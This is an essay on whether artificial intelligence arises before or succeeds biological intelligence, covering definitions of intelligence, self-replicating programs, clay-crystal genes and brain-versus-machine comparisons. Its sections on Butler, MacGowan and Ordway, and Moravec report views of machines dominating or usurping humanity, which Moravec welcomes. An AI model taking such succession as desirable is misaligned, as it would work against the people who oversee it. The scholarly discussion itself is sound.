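# Whether artificial intelligence succeeds biological intelligence, and whether a singularity would be recognised as it happened

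## The two questions and the ideas behind them

Biological intelligence is the intelligence of organisms produced by natural selection, such as crows, octopuses and human beings. Artificial intelligence is the intelligence of made things, which today means computers and the machines they control. Since the middle of the nineteenth century, some writers have proposed that artificial intelligence will eventually replace biological intelligence on Earth, and perhaps wherever technology develops.

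The proposal raises two questions. The first is whether the intelligence that arises on a planet is biological or artificial, either at the start or in the long run. The second is whether people living through a change from one to the other would know that it was happening. The second question arises only if biological minds build artificial ones that succeed them. If a planet's intelligence were artificial from the start, or stayed biological for good, there would be no change to notice.

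The transition, or handover, is the period in which artificial intelligence comes to exceed or replace biological intelligence as the main source of thought and decisions. Many writers call it the Singularity, meaning a change in technology so large that earlier ways of living and predicting stop working. To recognise a transition, people must believe at the time, and with good reason, that it is under way. This excludes a historian who dates the change a century later, and someone who announced it every year until it happened.

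### What counts as intelligence

The most useful definition of intelligence for comparing animals with machines is based on what a mind can do. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had collected earlier definitions, more than 70 by the count in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and looked for what those had in common. The range of environments matters as much as the goals because, as Legg and Hutter explain in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, an intelligent agent must cope with situations that nobody can fully anticipate. A program that plays perfect chess but can do nothing else scores badly on this measure.

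Legg and Hutter also gave the definition a mathematical form:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight, so an agent scores well by doing well in many environments, especially simple ones. Nobody can calculate K in general, so the formula is an ideal rather than a practical test. It contains no term for neurons, silicon, ancestry or feelings, so the definition alone does not determine which kind of mind scores higher.

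*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) argues that this definition suits goal-directed behaviour but becomes unclear where there is no definite goal, environment or reward, and proposes building on analogy instead. The objection is fair for intelligence in general, but it matters less here because a transition concerns who does the effective thinking and deciding, and those activities have goals.

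A narrower definition of intelligence can settle the first question by wording alone. One of the older definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection describes intelligence as the ability "of an organism" to solve new problems. Read strictly, that excludes machines, so they could never succeed biological intelligence. Requiring consciousness can also change the answer. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of the idea of self-reproducing machines, quotes at length an 1879 passage in which the novelist George Eliot imagined a planet of machines that carry out changes as intricate as human language without any awareness. Eliot's planet has gone through a transition by Legg and Hutter's definition, but if intelligence requires consciousness, intelligence there has ended.

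Wider definitions of intelligence make the second question harder to answer. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) counts any adaptive system that acquires and uses helpful internal structure within limits of energy, time and memory, whether that structure is learned or evolved, and held in one place or across a collective. Robert Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life, goes further and considers the view that evolution is a slow intelligence, in which a species tries out millions of organisms and stores what works in its genes. On that view, the oldest intelligence on Earth is billions of years older than the first brain. Firms and cities would also count, and they already mix people with machines, so it would be hard to say when thinking passed from people to machines.

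Definitions of intelligence also differ on whether to count resources. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* includes limits on energy and time in its definition, while *Universal Intelligence* calls such additions "either superfluous, or wrong." Suppose a machine outperformed every human being at every task but needed the output of a power station to do it. It would be more intelligent than a person by the definition in *Universal Intelligence*. Someone who measured achievement per unit of energy might disagree, and would then date the transition later.

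### Natural selection and cultural evolution

Natural selection works on anything that makes imperfect copies of itself. Offspring resemble their parents but differ slightly. Differences that help their owners survive and reproduce become more common in the next generation, and over many generations these small changes add up to new organs and new species. The process needs no foresight. It also doesn't need living tissue, as Alfred Marshall, later a leading economist, saw in about 1867. He imagined a machine of wheels and bands that could learn and build others like itself. The copies would vary a little by accident, those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest, and natural selection would be "in full operation."

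Cultural evolution is change in the knowledge, tools and customs that pass between individuals through learning. *Trust and Cooperation* (2022) quotes the biologist Peter Richerson and the anthropologist Robert Boyd, who define culture as information that affects behaviour and that individuals acquire from others through teaching, imitation and similar means. They argue that the capacity for culture arose as an adaptation, because culture can adjust to a changing environment faster than genes can.

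Several features of culture explain the speed. One generation can teach the next what it has learned, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit the strong arms he built up at work. *Food Security and Nutrition as the Neglected Missing Links in Cultural Evolution* (2022) contrasts genes, which pass mainly from parent to child, with ideas, which also spread between neighbours and strangers. In *After Life* (1989), the roboticist Hans Moravec adds that learning does not require growing a new body for each experiment, and that foresight lets a mind discard a bad plan before trying it.

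Rates of cultural and biological evolution are hard to compare because a trait that fluctuates seems to change quickly over ten years and hardly at all over ten thousand. Comparing short cultural records with long fossil records would therefore exaggerate the relative speed of cultural change. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (2012) found this effect in both kinds of data, corrected for it, and still found that cultural rates were significantly faster. The biological rates may even be overestimates, since some of the quick changes could be bodies adjusting to circumstances without genetic change. These rates measure change, which is not necessarily improvement, and they vary enormously. Farming and cities took thousands of years to spread, as *Schrödinger's What is Life?* (2023) points out, while new electronic gadgets take months.

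It is less certain whether culture has now taken over from genes in humans. *Did Down‐Regulated Instincts Enable Human Gene‐Culture Coevolution?* (2025) proposes that weaker instincts made room for learned behaviour, which made instincts matter still less, so the balance must keep shifting towards culture. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* (2023) notes that not everyone accepts that culture bypasses genetic evolution, though even the doubters grant culture a crucial role. Cultural evolution may also not be predictable, even if it is fast. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (2003), Steven Dick relies heavily on cultural evolution to argue that most intelligence in the universe may be artificial, but he concedes that it has no widely accepted theory or mechanism.

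Forecasts differ greatly depending on whether they are based on the history of life or the history of computers. The Time magazine essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's* predicted that humanity's successor would probably be made of silicon, but allowed about a million years for it to evolve, based on the history of life. That history is the wrong guide to timing, because silicon minds would be engineered. Moravec used the history of computers instead, and expected machines with the brain's computing power within decades.

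### Material, origin and reproduction

The words "biological" and "artificial" each cover several properties of a mind: what it is made of, how it came about, and whether it reproduces. In familiar cases these go together. People are made of living tissue, evolved by natural selection and have children, while computers are made of metal and silicon, are designed and don't reproduce. Other combinations are possible, and some appear often in writing about succession.

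| Case | Material | Origin | Reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human being | Living tissue | Natural selection | Yes |
| Organism with a genome that engineers wrote | Living tissue | Design | Yes |
| Present-day computer | Silicon and metal | Design | No; people and factories build each one |
| Marshall's imagined machine | Wheels and bands | Design, then natural selection | Yes |
| Scanned human brain running as software | Electronics | Natural selection for the pattern, design for the hardware | By copying |

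The engineered organism is artificial in origin, although it is flesh and blood. The scanned brain is harder to classify. It is artificial because it runs on a machine, but a person who expected to go on living that way would hardly say that something else had replaced human intelligence.

The usual argument for machine minds is that thinking depends on how a system is organised, not on what it is made of. Freitas holds that reasoning is a property of complex patterns, whatever material carries them. Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968) makes the same point with aeroplanes, which fly better than birds although they are made of quite different materials. The comparison works well for performance, because anyone can see whether something is flying. It does not answer the philosopher John Searle, who argued in 1980 that a machine could give all the right answers without understanding any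 of them. His objection matters a great deal to whether the successors have minds like ours, but much less to who ends up making the decisions.

The origin of minds affects how fast they can improve. Designed minds can improve at the pace of cultural change, whatever they are made of. The ability to reproduce affects how independent machines are of people, but machines without it could still take over most of the thinking on a planet as long as people kept building them. Samuel Butler, the first writer to treat machine succession at length, started from that situation.

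### Machine succession from Butler to Moravec

Butler was a Cambridge graduate who emigrated to New Zealand to farm sheep and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after arriving. On 13 June 1863, the Christchurch newspaper The Press published his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pseudonym Cellarius. In it, Butler compared the rapid development of machinery, from the lever to the steamship, with the slow progress of plants and animals, and suggested that usefulness to people had done for machines what natural selection did for living things. He wrote that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", because people were giving machines ever more power to regulate themselves, and this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to human beings.

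Humans would survive in this future, kept by machines as people kept horses and dogs in Butler's day. The machines would treat humans well because they would depend on them for food, repairs and reproduction. Butler allows that machines might eventually reproduce on their own, since machinery was already helping to make machinery, but he bases his argument instead on human dependence, which grows a little every day as more people spend their lives tending machines. He ends the letter by calling for the destruction of every machine. If readers find that impossible, he adds, then "the mischief is already done" and their servitude has begun.

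It is unclear how seriously to take this. Commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or to mock it, and Butler's own view kept changing. By 1865 Butler was describing machines as extra limbs that had helped to make people what they are. The novel *Erewhon* (1872) treated them as closer to parasites. It also answered the objection that no machine gives birth to a copy of itself, arguing that machines reproduce as a group, much as some plants reproduce only with the help of bees. Few machines by then were made without the help of other machines. Even so, the ending of the 1863 letter contains an early answer to the second question. In Butler's account, the machines do not take over on any particular day, and people discover what has happened only when they try to stop and find that they cannot.

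A century later, the idea had moved from satire to aerospace engineering. Roger MacGowan worked for the US Army Missile Command in Alabama and Frederick Ordway for the General Astronautics Research Corporation. Their *Intelligence in the Universe* (1966) covers subjects from the formation of stars to the workings of thought. Herbert Malamud wrote in *Is anybody out there?*, a 1967 review in Physics Today, that the book considers how common thinking beings, "both biological and automatic," might be in the universe. MacGowan treated thinking as information processing. According to Freitas, his scheme requires a thinking system to have input from its surroundings, memory, the ability to compare new information with old (deduction), the ability to revise its generalisations in the light of experience (induction), and output. A computer can in principle have all of these, so MacGowan and Ordway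 wrote that a general-purpose computer can think by any definition of thinking, provided the definition is explicit. Playboy called that proviso "the joker," since there are about as many definitions of thinking as there are thinkers.

Their claim about succession was blunter than Butler's. In a passage that Dick quotes, they wrote that a biological society that develops highly intelligent automata "must resign itself to being completely dominated and controlled by automata." They thought a society could avoid this only by keeping the machines well below its own intellectual level and destroying them or wiping their memories at regular intervals. The whole argument depends on the step from greater intelligence to control, which the quoted passage asserts without defending. Few readers took the matter up. Dick attributes this to the book appearing in the same year as a far more famous one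 on the same subject, by Iosif Shklovskii and Carl Sagan, which mostly assumed that extraterrestrials would be biological.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea a mechanism and a timetable in *Mind Children* (1988). He borrowed the mechanism from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, whose 1982 book *Genetic Takeover* argued, according to *Memetic Takeover*, that one carrier of heredity had replaced another more than once in the history of life. Moravec thought another such replacement was under way. The earliest organisms depended almost entirely on their genes, but humans also depend on culture, a huge and growing store of information in nervous systems, libraries and computers, which machines do more to maintain each year. Moravec expected that once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture would no longer need human biology and the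 human race would be "usurped by its own artificial progeny," a prospect he welcomed.

Moravec based his timetable on the retina. In *After Life*, his own adaptation of the book, he starts with the million nerve fibres that carry signals out of it. Each fibre delivers about ten results a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to produce one, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions a second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor between the two, 10,000, which gives 10 trillion instructions a second for the whole brain. Computing had been getting 1,000 times cheaper every twenty years. At that rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer would do so in forty, around 2030.

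The compromise factor hardly affects the date, though it looks like the weak point. At Moravec's rate of progress, a tenfold error in either direction moves the date by less than seven years. A larger uncertainty is whether enough computing power would produce intelligence, since the calculation covers only hardware. Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, which would give machines abilities a few at a time, in roughly the order animals acquired them.

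Moravec called the resulting world "postbiological." Dick extended the idea from Earth to the whole universe, and defined a postbiological universe more exactly as one in which most intelligence has evolved beyond flesh and blood. Dick points out that the term can't mean a universe with no biological intelligence, because humans exist. By the same definition, a planet could be postbiological with billions of people still living on it.

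## Whether the first intelligence on a planet could be non-biological

The earliest intelligence on a planet without visitors is almost certainly biological, because computers need makers and nobody knows of another non-living system that could develop intelligence by itself. Artificial intelligence could come earliest on a planet that machines reach from elsewhere. The answer also depends on whether "first" means earliest.

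### What "first" can mean

"First" can also mean first to reach general intelligence, the ability to handle a very wide range of problems. Humans reached it first on Earth if the standard is what an ordinary adult can do. If the standard is matching the best experts in every field at once, no person has ever met it, and a machine could be the first mind on Earth to do so. Somebody has to build that machine, so artificial intelligence can come first in this sense only at a level above that of its makers.

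The "first" intelligence on a planet can also mean the first to survive for many millions of years. That intelligence could be artificial, because a biological species might think for a few hundred thousand years and then die out or hand over to machines.

Tolley (2020), in *Distinguishing Between Biological and Machine Civilization Techno-signatures*, expects any civilisation's first emissaries to other stars to be robots, since they cope with space better than living bodies do. Radio signals, industrial gases and large structures could all come from living beings or from machines, and astronomers cannot tell which through a telescope. Technology on a planet with no trace of life would be the best evidence of a machine civilisation, but living beings on another world might be running the equipment.

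### The dependency argument

The case for biology being earliest in time goes like this:

1. Intelligence needs a great deal of intricate working structure, far too much to come together by chance.
2. Such structure comes either from a designer or from a process that builds it up in small steps without foresight.
3. A designer is already intelligent, so the very first intelligence had no designer.
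4. The only known process that builds up such structure without foresight is natural selection. It needs things that copy themselves and pass on differences that affect their success.
5. Living things meet these conditions. The known non-living candidates either fail to meet them or need a designer to get started.

The first intelligence therefore evolved in living things. Tolley assumes this, writing that machine life depends on intelligent biological life having evolved first. Dick writes that biological evolution, however long it runs, produces only more advanced biology. He treats artificial intelligence as a product of culture, which requires minds.

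The last premise is the weakest, because it rests on a survey of known candidates and someone may find a new one. Two candidates deserve a close look: crystals, which need no designer, and computer programs that start copying themselves without being written to do so.

### Clay crystals and genetic takeover

Graham Cairns-Smith, the Glasgow chemist whose idea of genetic takeover Moravec borrowed, proposed that the first things to evolve on Earth were crystals of clay. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1985 that he thought organic life too "high tech" to have come first. Clay is much simpler. It forms when water weathers rock, and it grows in layers with irregularities, such as an aluminium atom where silicon would normally be. If each new layer copies the irregularities of the layer below, the crystal carries information. When it breaks, each piece keeps growing and carries the same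 pattern. Patterns that help a crystal grow faster or stay put in a stream would then become more common.

Some organic molecules stick to clay and may speed its growth, so clay crystals that attracted or produced such molecules would do better than others. Over time the molecules could become elaborate enough to copy themselves without the clay. *The Origin of Life* (2017) describes this as a transition from mineral templates to the nucleic acids that carry heredity today. Cairns-Smith compared the clay to the scaffolding that builders use to put up a stone arch and then remove.

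Genetic takeover doesn't depend on clay. Many researchers think that early life used RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, both to store information and to speed up chemical reactions. *The emergence of DNA in the RNA world* (2015) calls this the most popular idea in the field, and simulates the later takeover by DNA.

The evidence for clay genes is poor. Cairns-Smith admitted in 1985 that he had no hard evidence. In their book on the major transitions in evolution, the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry accepted that crystals multiply and that different crystals might grow at different speeds. But they argued that a crystal has heredity only if it copies its pattern of errors, and that nobody had convincingly shown that clay does. Tim Tyler's *A. G. Cairns-Smith*, a collection of writings about the chemist, reproduces the passage.

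Bullard, Freudenthal and colleagues (2007), in *Test of Cairns-Smith's 'crystals-as-genes' hypothesis*, looked for such copying in a crystal that is easier to study than clay. They split "mother" crystals of potassium hydrogen phthalate, let the pieces grow, and used luminescent dyes to compare the pattern of defects in mothers and daughters. They stressed the need to understand how new defects start. A new defect in a daughter is a copying error, and too many errors would erase what the mother passed on.

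A group at the California Institute of Technology got crystals to copy information reliably. According to Caltech's *Researchers Demonstrate Possible Primitive Mechanism of Chemical Info Self-Replication*, Rebecca Schulman, Bernard Yurke and Erik Winfree grew crystals that carried a sequence of ones and zeros, broke them by mechanical force, and let the pieces grow again, without enzymes. Winfree thinks growing and breaking should be enough for Darwinian evolution, though not in crystals that only repeat a message, as these did. The result makes Cairns-Smith's mechanism more plausible, but it is weak evidence for what minerals in a stream could do, because the researchers built the crystals from DNA tiles they had designed.

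Experiments with real clay have had more modest results. *Clays and the Origin of Life* (2022) reports one in which a single particle of a zinc-rich clay caused much more of it to form at 70 °C, although the clay had originally been synthesised at 90 °C. This doesn't show that the particle passed on any particular pattern, and the review describes clay as more promising as a catalyst for organic chemistry.

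Even if Cairns-Smith was right that the first evolving things on Earth were mineral, the first intelligent ones would not have been, unless clay had evolved something like a brain before organic molecules took over. Maynard Smith and Szathmáry doubted that clay could become complex enough even to give rise to RNA. In his account, organic molecules could get started only because clay was already there, just as the mach​ine takeover that Moravec predicted depends on human beings to start it.

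### Programs that began to copy themselves

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with random programs, and some began to reproduce. No one has shown that clay can do this. A typical run had 131,072 programs, each 64 bytes long. The language was an adaptation of Brainfuck, which its inventor made as small as possible. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were working instructions. These moved two pointers along the program, added or subtracted one, copied a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or made a loop.

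In each round, the computer joined randomly chosen programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program for a limited number of steps, and then split it in two again. Instructions and data shared the same space, so a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The researchers set no goal or reward. If a program happened to copy itself over its partner, there were then two copies of it.

Self-replicating programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could detect a takeover because a memory full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Lucky starting conditions explain very few of these cases, as only 3 runs in 1,000 showed a takeover within the first 128 rounds. Random mutation wasn't necessary either, since about half the runs still produced a takeover with mutation switched off and a fixed schedule of pairings. The researchers concluded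 that replicators arise mainly because programs rewrite themselves and one another.

Two of the original researchers have since helped to overturn part of that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that identifies a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it dies out before spreading. Interacting programs produced their first replicator after about 5 million tests on average, while drawing every byte at random took 29 million. But when the researchers made half the bytes instructions, random drawing took only 450,000 tests, and another small adjustment reduced that to 94,000. Interaction was still necessary for a replicator to spread, but it was not an especially good way of finding one.

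The choice of language also matters a lot. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, in which the shortest replicator they could write by hand took 60 bytes. No replicator appeared by itself, even after billions of executions, and none appeared in a variant that allowed a 25-byte replicator. When the researchers planted a replicator in either language, it often took over, so evolution could run in these languages once it had started, but a replicator was too unlikely to arise by chance.

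These experiments show that copying, heredity and selection can begin outside living tissue without anyone designing the first replicator, but not that this could happen on a planet without engineers. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) notes that the programs ran on a fixed interpreter, the software that reads each instruction and carries it out. People had written the interpreter and built the computer it ran on. Without engineers, some equivalent system that reads strings of symbols and acts on them would have to arise naturally. Cells have such a system for reading genes, but because cells are alive, they aren't an example of one arising without biology.

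Even a natural computer might not be able to evolve, because evolution also requires reproduction, and the ability to compute does not guarantee the ability to reproduce. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová, 2025) describes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change state according to their neighbours, which can run any computer program but in which nothing can replicate in more than a trivial way. Its computing elements mark the cells they pass through, and any element that enters cells marked by another stops for good. Information therefore cannot pass between elements, and no pattern can go on making working copies of itself.

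Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) took a step from replication towards intelligence in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes, running on a simulated Z80, a simple 8-bit processor. They divided the programs into 32 groups and gave each group a formula to calculate. A program that got its formula right could interact with others in up to 100% of rounds, compared with 30% for one that failed. Even a successful program still had to copy itself, because the system did not copy programs automatically.

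The abilities to copy and to calculate both evolved from random bytes. The earliest successful replicators needed all 32 bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they displaced programs that could calculate. More compact replicators then took over, which left room for calculation, and the programs solved some quadratic and cubic formulas. They solved the harder ones only when programs from different groups occasionally interacted, which let a solution to an easy formula become the starting point for a harder one. Isolated populations 32 times as large, each working on a single formula, solved only the simplest.

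That failure is good evidence for the premise that complex abilities have to build up in steps. But calculating a cubic is a long way from thought. It is a very narrow skill, and people chose the formulas and arranged the rewards. Cicala and colleagues also found that programs solved more of the hard tasks when the system did the copying for them, so having to evolve reproduction as well was a handicap.

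### A machine from another star

The only clear way for artificial intelligence to come first on a planet is to arrive from elsewhere. If an intelligent probe landed on a planet with only microbial life, and then repaired itself and built more probes, the first intelligence there would be artificial, and it might be the only one for billions of years.

Dick estimates that intelligence could have evolved in our galaxy four to five billion years ago, around the time the Earth formed, so an intelligent probe could in principle have reached Earth before there were any animals. There is no evidence that one did. The physicist Frank Tipler, whose argument Dick discusses, reasoned that an advanced extraterrestrial civilisation would fill the galaxy with self-reproducing probes, so their absence here is evidence that no such civilisation exists.

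The probe still needed a maker. If that maker was also a machine, it needed a maker too, but in a universe 13.7 billion years old the chain must have begun with an intelligence that nobody built. The dependency argument therefore holds for the universe as a whole, but not necessarily for every planet.

A reader's comment beneath Tolley's essay suggests that somebody elsewhere may have manufactured the first organism on Earth. Human beings would then be the distant descendants of an artefact. Their intelligence would still be biological, because the brain would have evolved from the first cell by natural selection alone. But it would owe its existence to an earlier intelligence, whereas the dependency argument says that the first intelligence on a planet does not need one.

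### Whether the answer is true by definition

A sceptic could reply that this argument favours biology only because it defines life so broadly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues treat "pre-life" as becoming life when self-replicators appear, whatever they are made of. According to *Understanding the Role of Layered Minerals* (2024), Gustaf Arrhenius claimed that minerals assemble themselves, reproduce and can evolve, and so meet the minimal definition of life. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020) rejects the requirement that life be based on carbon, calling it "terracentric". If anything that evolves unaided is alive, then any mind that evolved unaided would be biological, even a thinking crystal.

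The sceptic is right that the wide definition makes part of the question empty, because any intelligence that evolved by itself would count as a new kind of biology. Under a narrow definition that requires organic chemistry, the thinking crystal would be non-biological, but it still wouldn't be artificial, since nobody made it.

Changing the definition of life doesn't answer the more interesting questions. Chemists can still ask whether anything other than carbon compounds could support enough evolution to produce a mind, and the failures with clay are evidence about that under any definition. According to the dependency argument, intelligence never arises without either natural selection or a designer, and a thinking system with neither in its history would refute this. However life is defined, a planet can't start out with computers unless someone brings them there.

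### Whether a biosphere or a society was intelligent first

Some researchers think something larger than an organism can be intelligent, which might make the first intelligence on Earth much older than the first brain. Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, define planetary intelligence as the "acquisition and application of collective knowledge" on the scale of a whole planet, built into the way its air, water, rock and life work together. They describe the international response to ozone-destroying chemicals as only "nascent" planetary intelligence, because individuals and governments still made the decisions separately.

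Frank and colleagues begin their case for a much older intelligence with microbes. Bacteria sense their surroundings, signal to one another, and change their behaviour when enough of them are present. Some species hunt in packs, and experiments have found memory and learning in bacteria. Microbes also changed the whole planet, most dramatically about 2.5 billion years ago, when oxygen-producing bacteria made the gas abundant in the air. Frank and colleagues point out that oxygen may rise or fall on a lifeless planet without anything there treating the change as a signal. On Earth, living things respond to the change, and methane-producing microbes may help to keep oxygen below 30% of the atmosphere. They rank a mature biosphere above present-day industrial civilisation in planetary intelligence, because industry is undermining the conditions it depends on.

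Even if Frank and colleagues are right that a biosphere can be intelligent, the first intelligence was biological, because it consisted of organisms. Only its date and size would change. It is less clear that regulating a planet counts as intelligence, since a thermostat also responds to a signal and keeps a room within limits. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, but the biosphere has had only one planet, and its goal is hard to identify. Frank and colleagues report the view that early methane-producing microbes altered the atmosphere enough to set off the first global ice age. They would assign that episode to an immature biosphere, but it suggests that large effects on a planet are poor evidence of knowledge.

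It is also hard to explain how such an intelligence could arise, because natural selection improves things that reproduce, and the Earth does not reproduce. Biologists raised this objection to the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life keeps the planet habitable. Frank and colleagues, who build on that hypothesis, acknowledge the objection and cite newer work on how evolution might favour stabilising feedbacks without planets having to reproduce. Such work could explain stability, but explaining planetary knowledge would take much more.

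Frank and colleagues cite the slime mould because it can find its way through a maze. Briggs makes a cruder objection in *Emergence Cannot Explain Intelligence*, saying that the mould merely follows an algorithm. Every computer does the same, so the objection would exclude artificial intelligence too.

Societies are more plausible candidates for the first intelligence than the biosphere, since insect colonies make decisions together, but they were probably not the earliest. The evidence that bacterial swarms are intelligent includes abilities that single bacteria already have, such as sensing their surroundings and reacting to them, so if a definition of intelligence is loose enough to include the swarm, single cells probably met it first. General intelligence, however, may have appeared in human groups before it appeared in any individual. Frank and colleagues hold that human intelligence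 comes mainly from social behaviour, and no one person could have worked out farming, metalworking and navigation alone. A group that shared what its members learned could handle a wider range of problems than any of them.

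## Why artificial intelligence might surpass biological intelligence

Even if natural selection has to produce a planet's earliest minds, more capable ones could arise another way. Many scientists expect machines to overtake living brains for physical reasons. In Nautilus' *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic* (2015), the cosmologist Martin Rees argued that chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" organic brains, that human brains may already be close to those limits, and that silicon computers don't face them. Rees thought people still disagreed about "the rate of travel, not the direction of travel", with the cautious expecting the change to take centuries rather than decades. Even centuries are very short compared with the time humans took to evolve.

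### Brains and machines in numbers

Rees gives no measurements, but approximate figures for brains and computers support much of his case.

| | Human brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | Up to 120 metres a second | 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | Rarely more than a few hundred firings a second per neuron | Billions of cycles a second |
| Size | 1.4 kilograms | As large as a data centre, or several linked together |
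| Power | 20 watts | 1,000 watts for a leading AI chip, a gigawatt for the largest data centres |
| Making another | 20 years to raise and educate a person | Minutes or hours to copy a trained model |
| Language needed for fluency | Under 100 million words | Trillions of words |

Signal speed limits the size of a brain more than the size of a computer. The fastest nerve signals take about a thousandth of a second to cross a human brain, and in that time light in an optical fibre travels 200 kilometres. Signals would take longer to cross a much larger brain, whereas a computer could spread across a city and still pass messages between its parts faster than a brain does. The birth canal and the body's energy supply also limit the size of human brains, which already use about a fifth of the body's energy at rest.

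Total computing power is a better basis for comparing chips with brains than switching speed, because each neuron combines thousands of inputs and billions of neurons work at once. A chip that switches ten million times faster than a neuron therefore does not think ten million times faster than a brain. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10 trillion instructions a second, and a leading AI chip now performs about 1,000 trillion simple operations a second. But chips passed Moravec's figure around 2016, when no program could write a coherent essay, so fast hardware alone was not enough.

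The ability to be copied may be the largest advantage machines have. A trained model is essentially a long list of numbers. If it has a trillion of them, at one byte each, a 10-gigabit network link can transfer the whole model in under 15 minutes, and the copy can do whatever the original could. Speech carries about 40 bits a second, so conveying the same amount of information by talking would take more than 6,000 years. Engineers can also train many copies on different material at once and merge what they learn into one model, which is not possible with people. Computers can keep exact records for as long as someone maintains them, while people forget and die. Current models do not use this advantage fully, because what a model works out in one conversation is lost unless someone saves it or trains a model on it.

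Machines also tolerate space better than living things do. At the speed of the Voyager 1 probe, a journey to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take about 75,000 years, and a machine could spend it switched off. Radiation damages chips as well as cells, but chips need no air, food or water. Rees expects machines to prefer space to the Earth's surface because they could build very large structures there.

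Brains have two clear advantages over machines. They use less energy, and they learn from less data. A brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in its first twenty years, which a gigawatt data centre uses in 13 seconds. This comparison overstates the brain's advantage, since a data centre can serve millions of people at once, but it still shows how little energy a brain needs. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion words and word fragments, more than 100,000 times as many words as a child encounters before becoming fluent. Expensive energy limits how many machines a society can run, though a rich society can build more power stations. The need for data is harder to solve with money, because some subjects, such as a new disease, offer few examples to learn from. Copying helps with this too, since what one machine learns can be copied to the others.

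People could also try to improve the brain. In a later article for The Conversation, Rees suggests that genetic modification and implanted technology might come first and lead to fully artificial intelligence. Genetic changes would take twenty years to show results, because the people who received them would have to grow up first, and their neurons would still be slow. Implants could work sooner. But in a mind that was part brain and part computer, engineers could replace the computer every year but not the brain, so the artificial share of the thinking would probably keep growing.

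Rees overstates his case when he treats silicon as having no limits. Chips overheat if engineers pack them too tightly, no signal travels faster than light, and computing takes energy. His argument needs only the weaker claim that silicon's limits are much higher than the brain's, and most of the figures support that.

### From faster hardware to influence

A machine could have every physical advantage and still be stupid. To get from hardware to succession, the argument needs three premises:

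1. Human-level machine intelligence is possible.
2. Nothing fixes the ceiling at the human level.
3. Capability turns into influence.

If human-level machines are possible and the limit on machine intelligence is above the human level, machines can become more capable than people, provided somebody keeps building them. That alone would give people very powerful tools. There would be a transition from biological to artificial intelligence only if the machines' capability also gave them influence over what happens.

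The main evidence that human-level machines are possible is the brain, a physical system that thinks. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, questioned this inference in a 2017 essay on what he called the myth of superhuman AI. The theory that any computer can imitate any other assumes unlimited memory and time. In practice both are limited, so the material matters, and in Kelly's view only something very like living tissue could think very like a person. He may be right, but a machine does not have to think like a person to be as intelligent. Kelly expects AI to be valuable mainly because it thinks differently.

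Kelly also asks why human beings could not already be at the maximum of intelligence, given that temperature, speed and every other physical quantity seem to be finite. A finite limit can still be far above the human level. The width of the pelvis and the food our ancestors could find limited the size of the human brain, and it would be a strange coincidence if these had stopped its growth exactly at the limit of thought. Speed alone could take a machine past the human level. A machine that reasoned just like a good engineer, but a hundred times faster, would do a century's thinking in a year.

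Kelly is more persuasive on whether capability leads to influence. He calls the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Nobody can cure cancer just by reading everything about it and thinking hard, because someone has to run experiments, and cells take time to grow. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a collider to learn anything new about particles. Simulations help less than one might hope, because they have to leave something out to run faster than reality.

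These delays are a good reason to doubt that clever machines would transform the world overnight, but they wouldn't necessarily keep people ahead, because human researchers have to wait for the same cells and colliders. If experiments are scarce, whoever chooses them best and learns the most from each one has the advantage.

### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly's best-known objection is that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence is not one quantity. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, far beyond any person's ability, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly thinks of each mind as a bundle of abilities, and he expects engineering trade-offs to prevent any one mind from being best at everything. He points out that after two centuries of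 industry, machines as a class beat people at physical feats, but no single machine beats an average person at all of them.

An overall ranking depends on how much weight each ability gets. Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence produces one number only because it fixes a weight for every environment. If people do better in some environments and machines in others, changing the weights can change which ranks higher.

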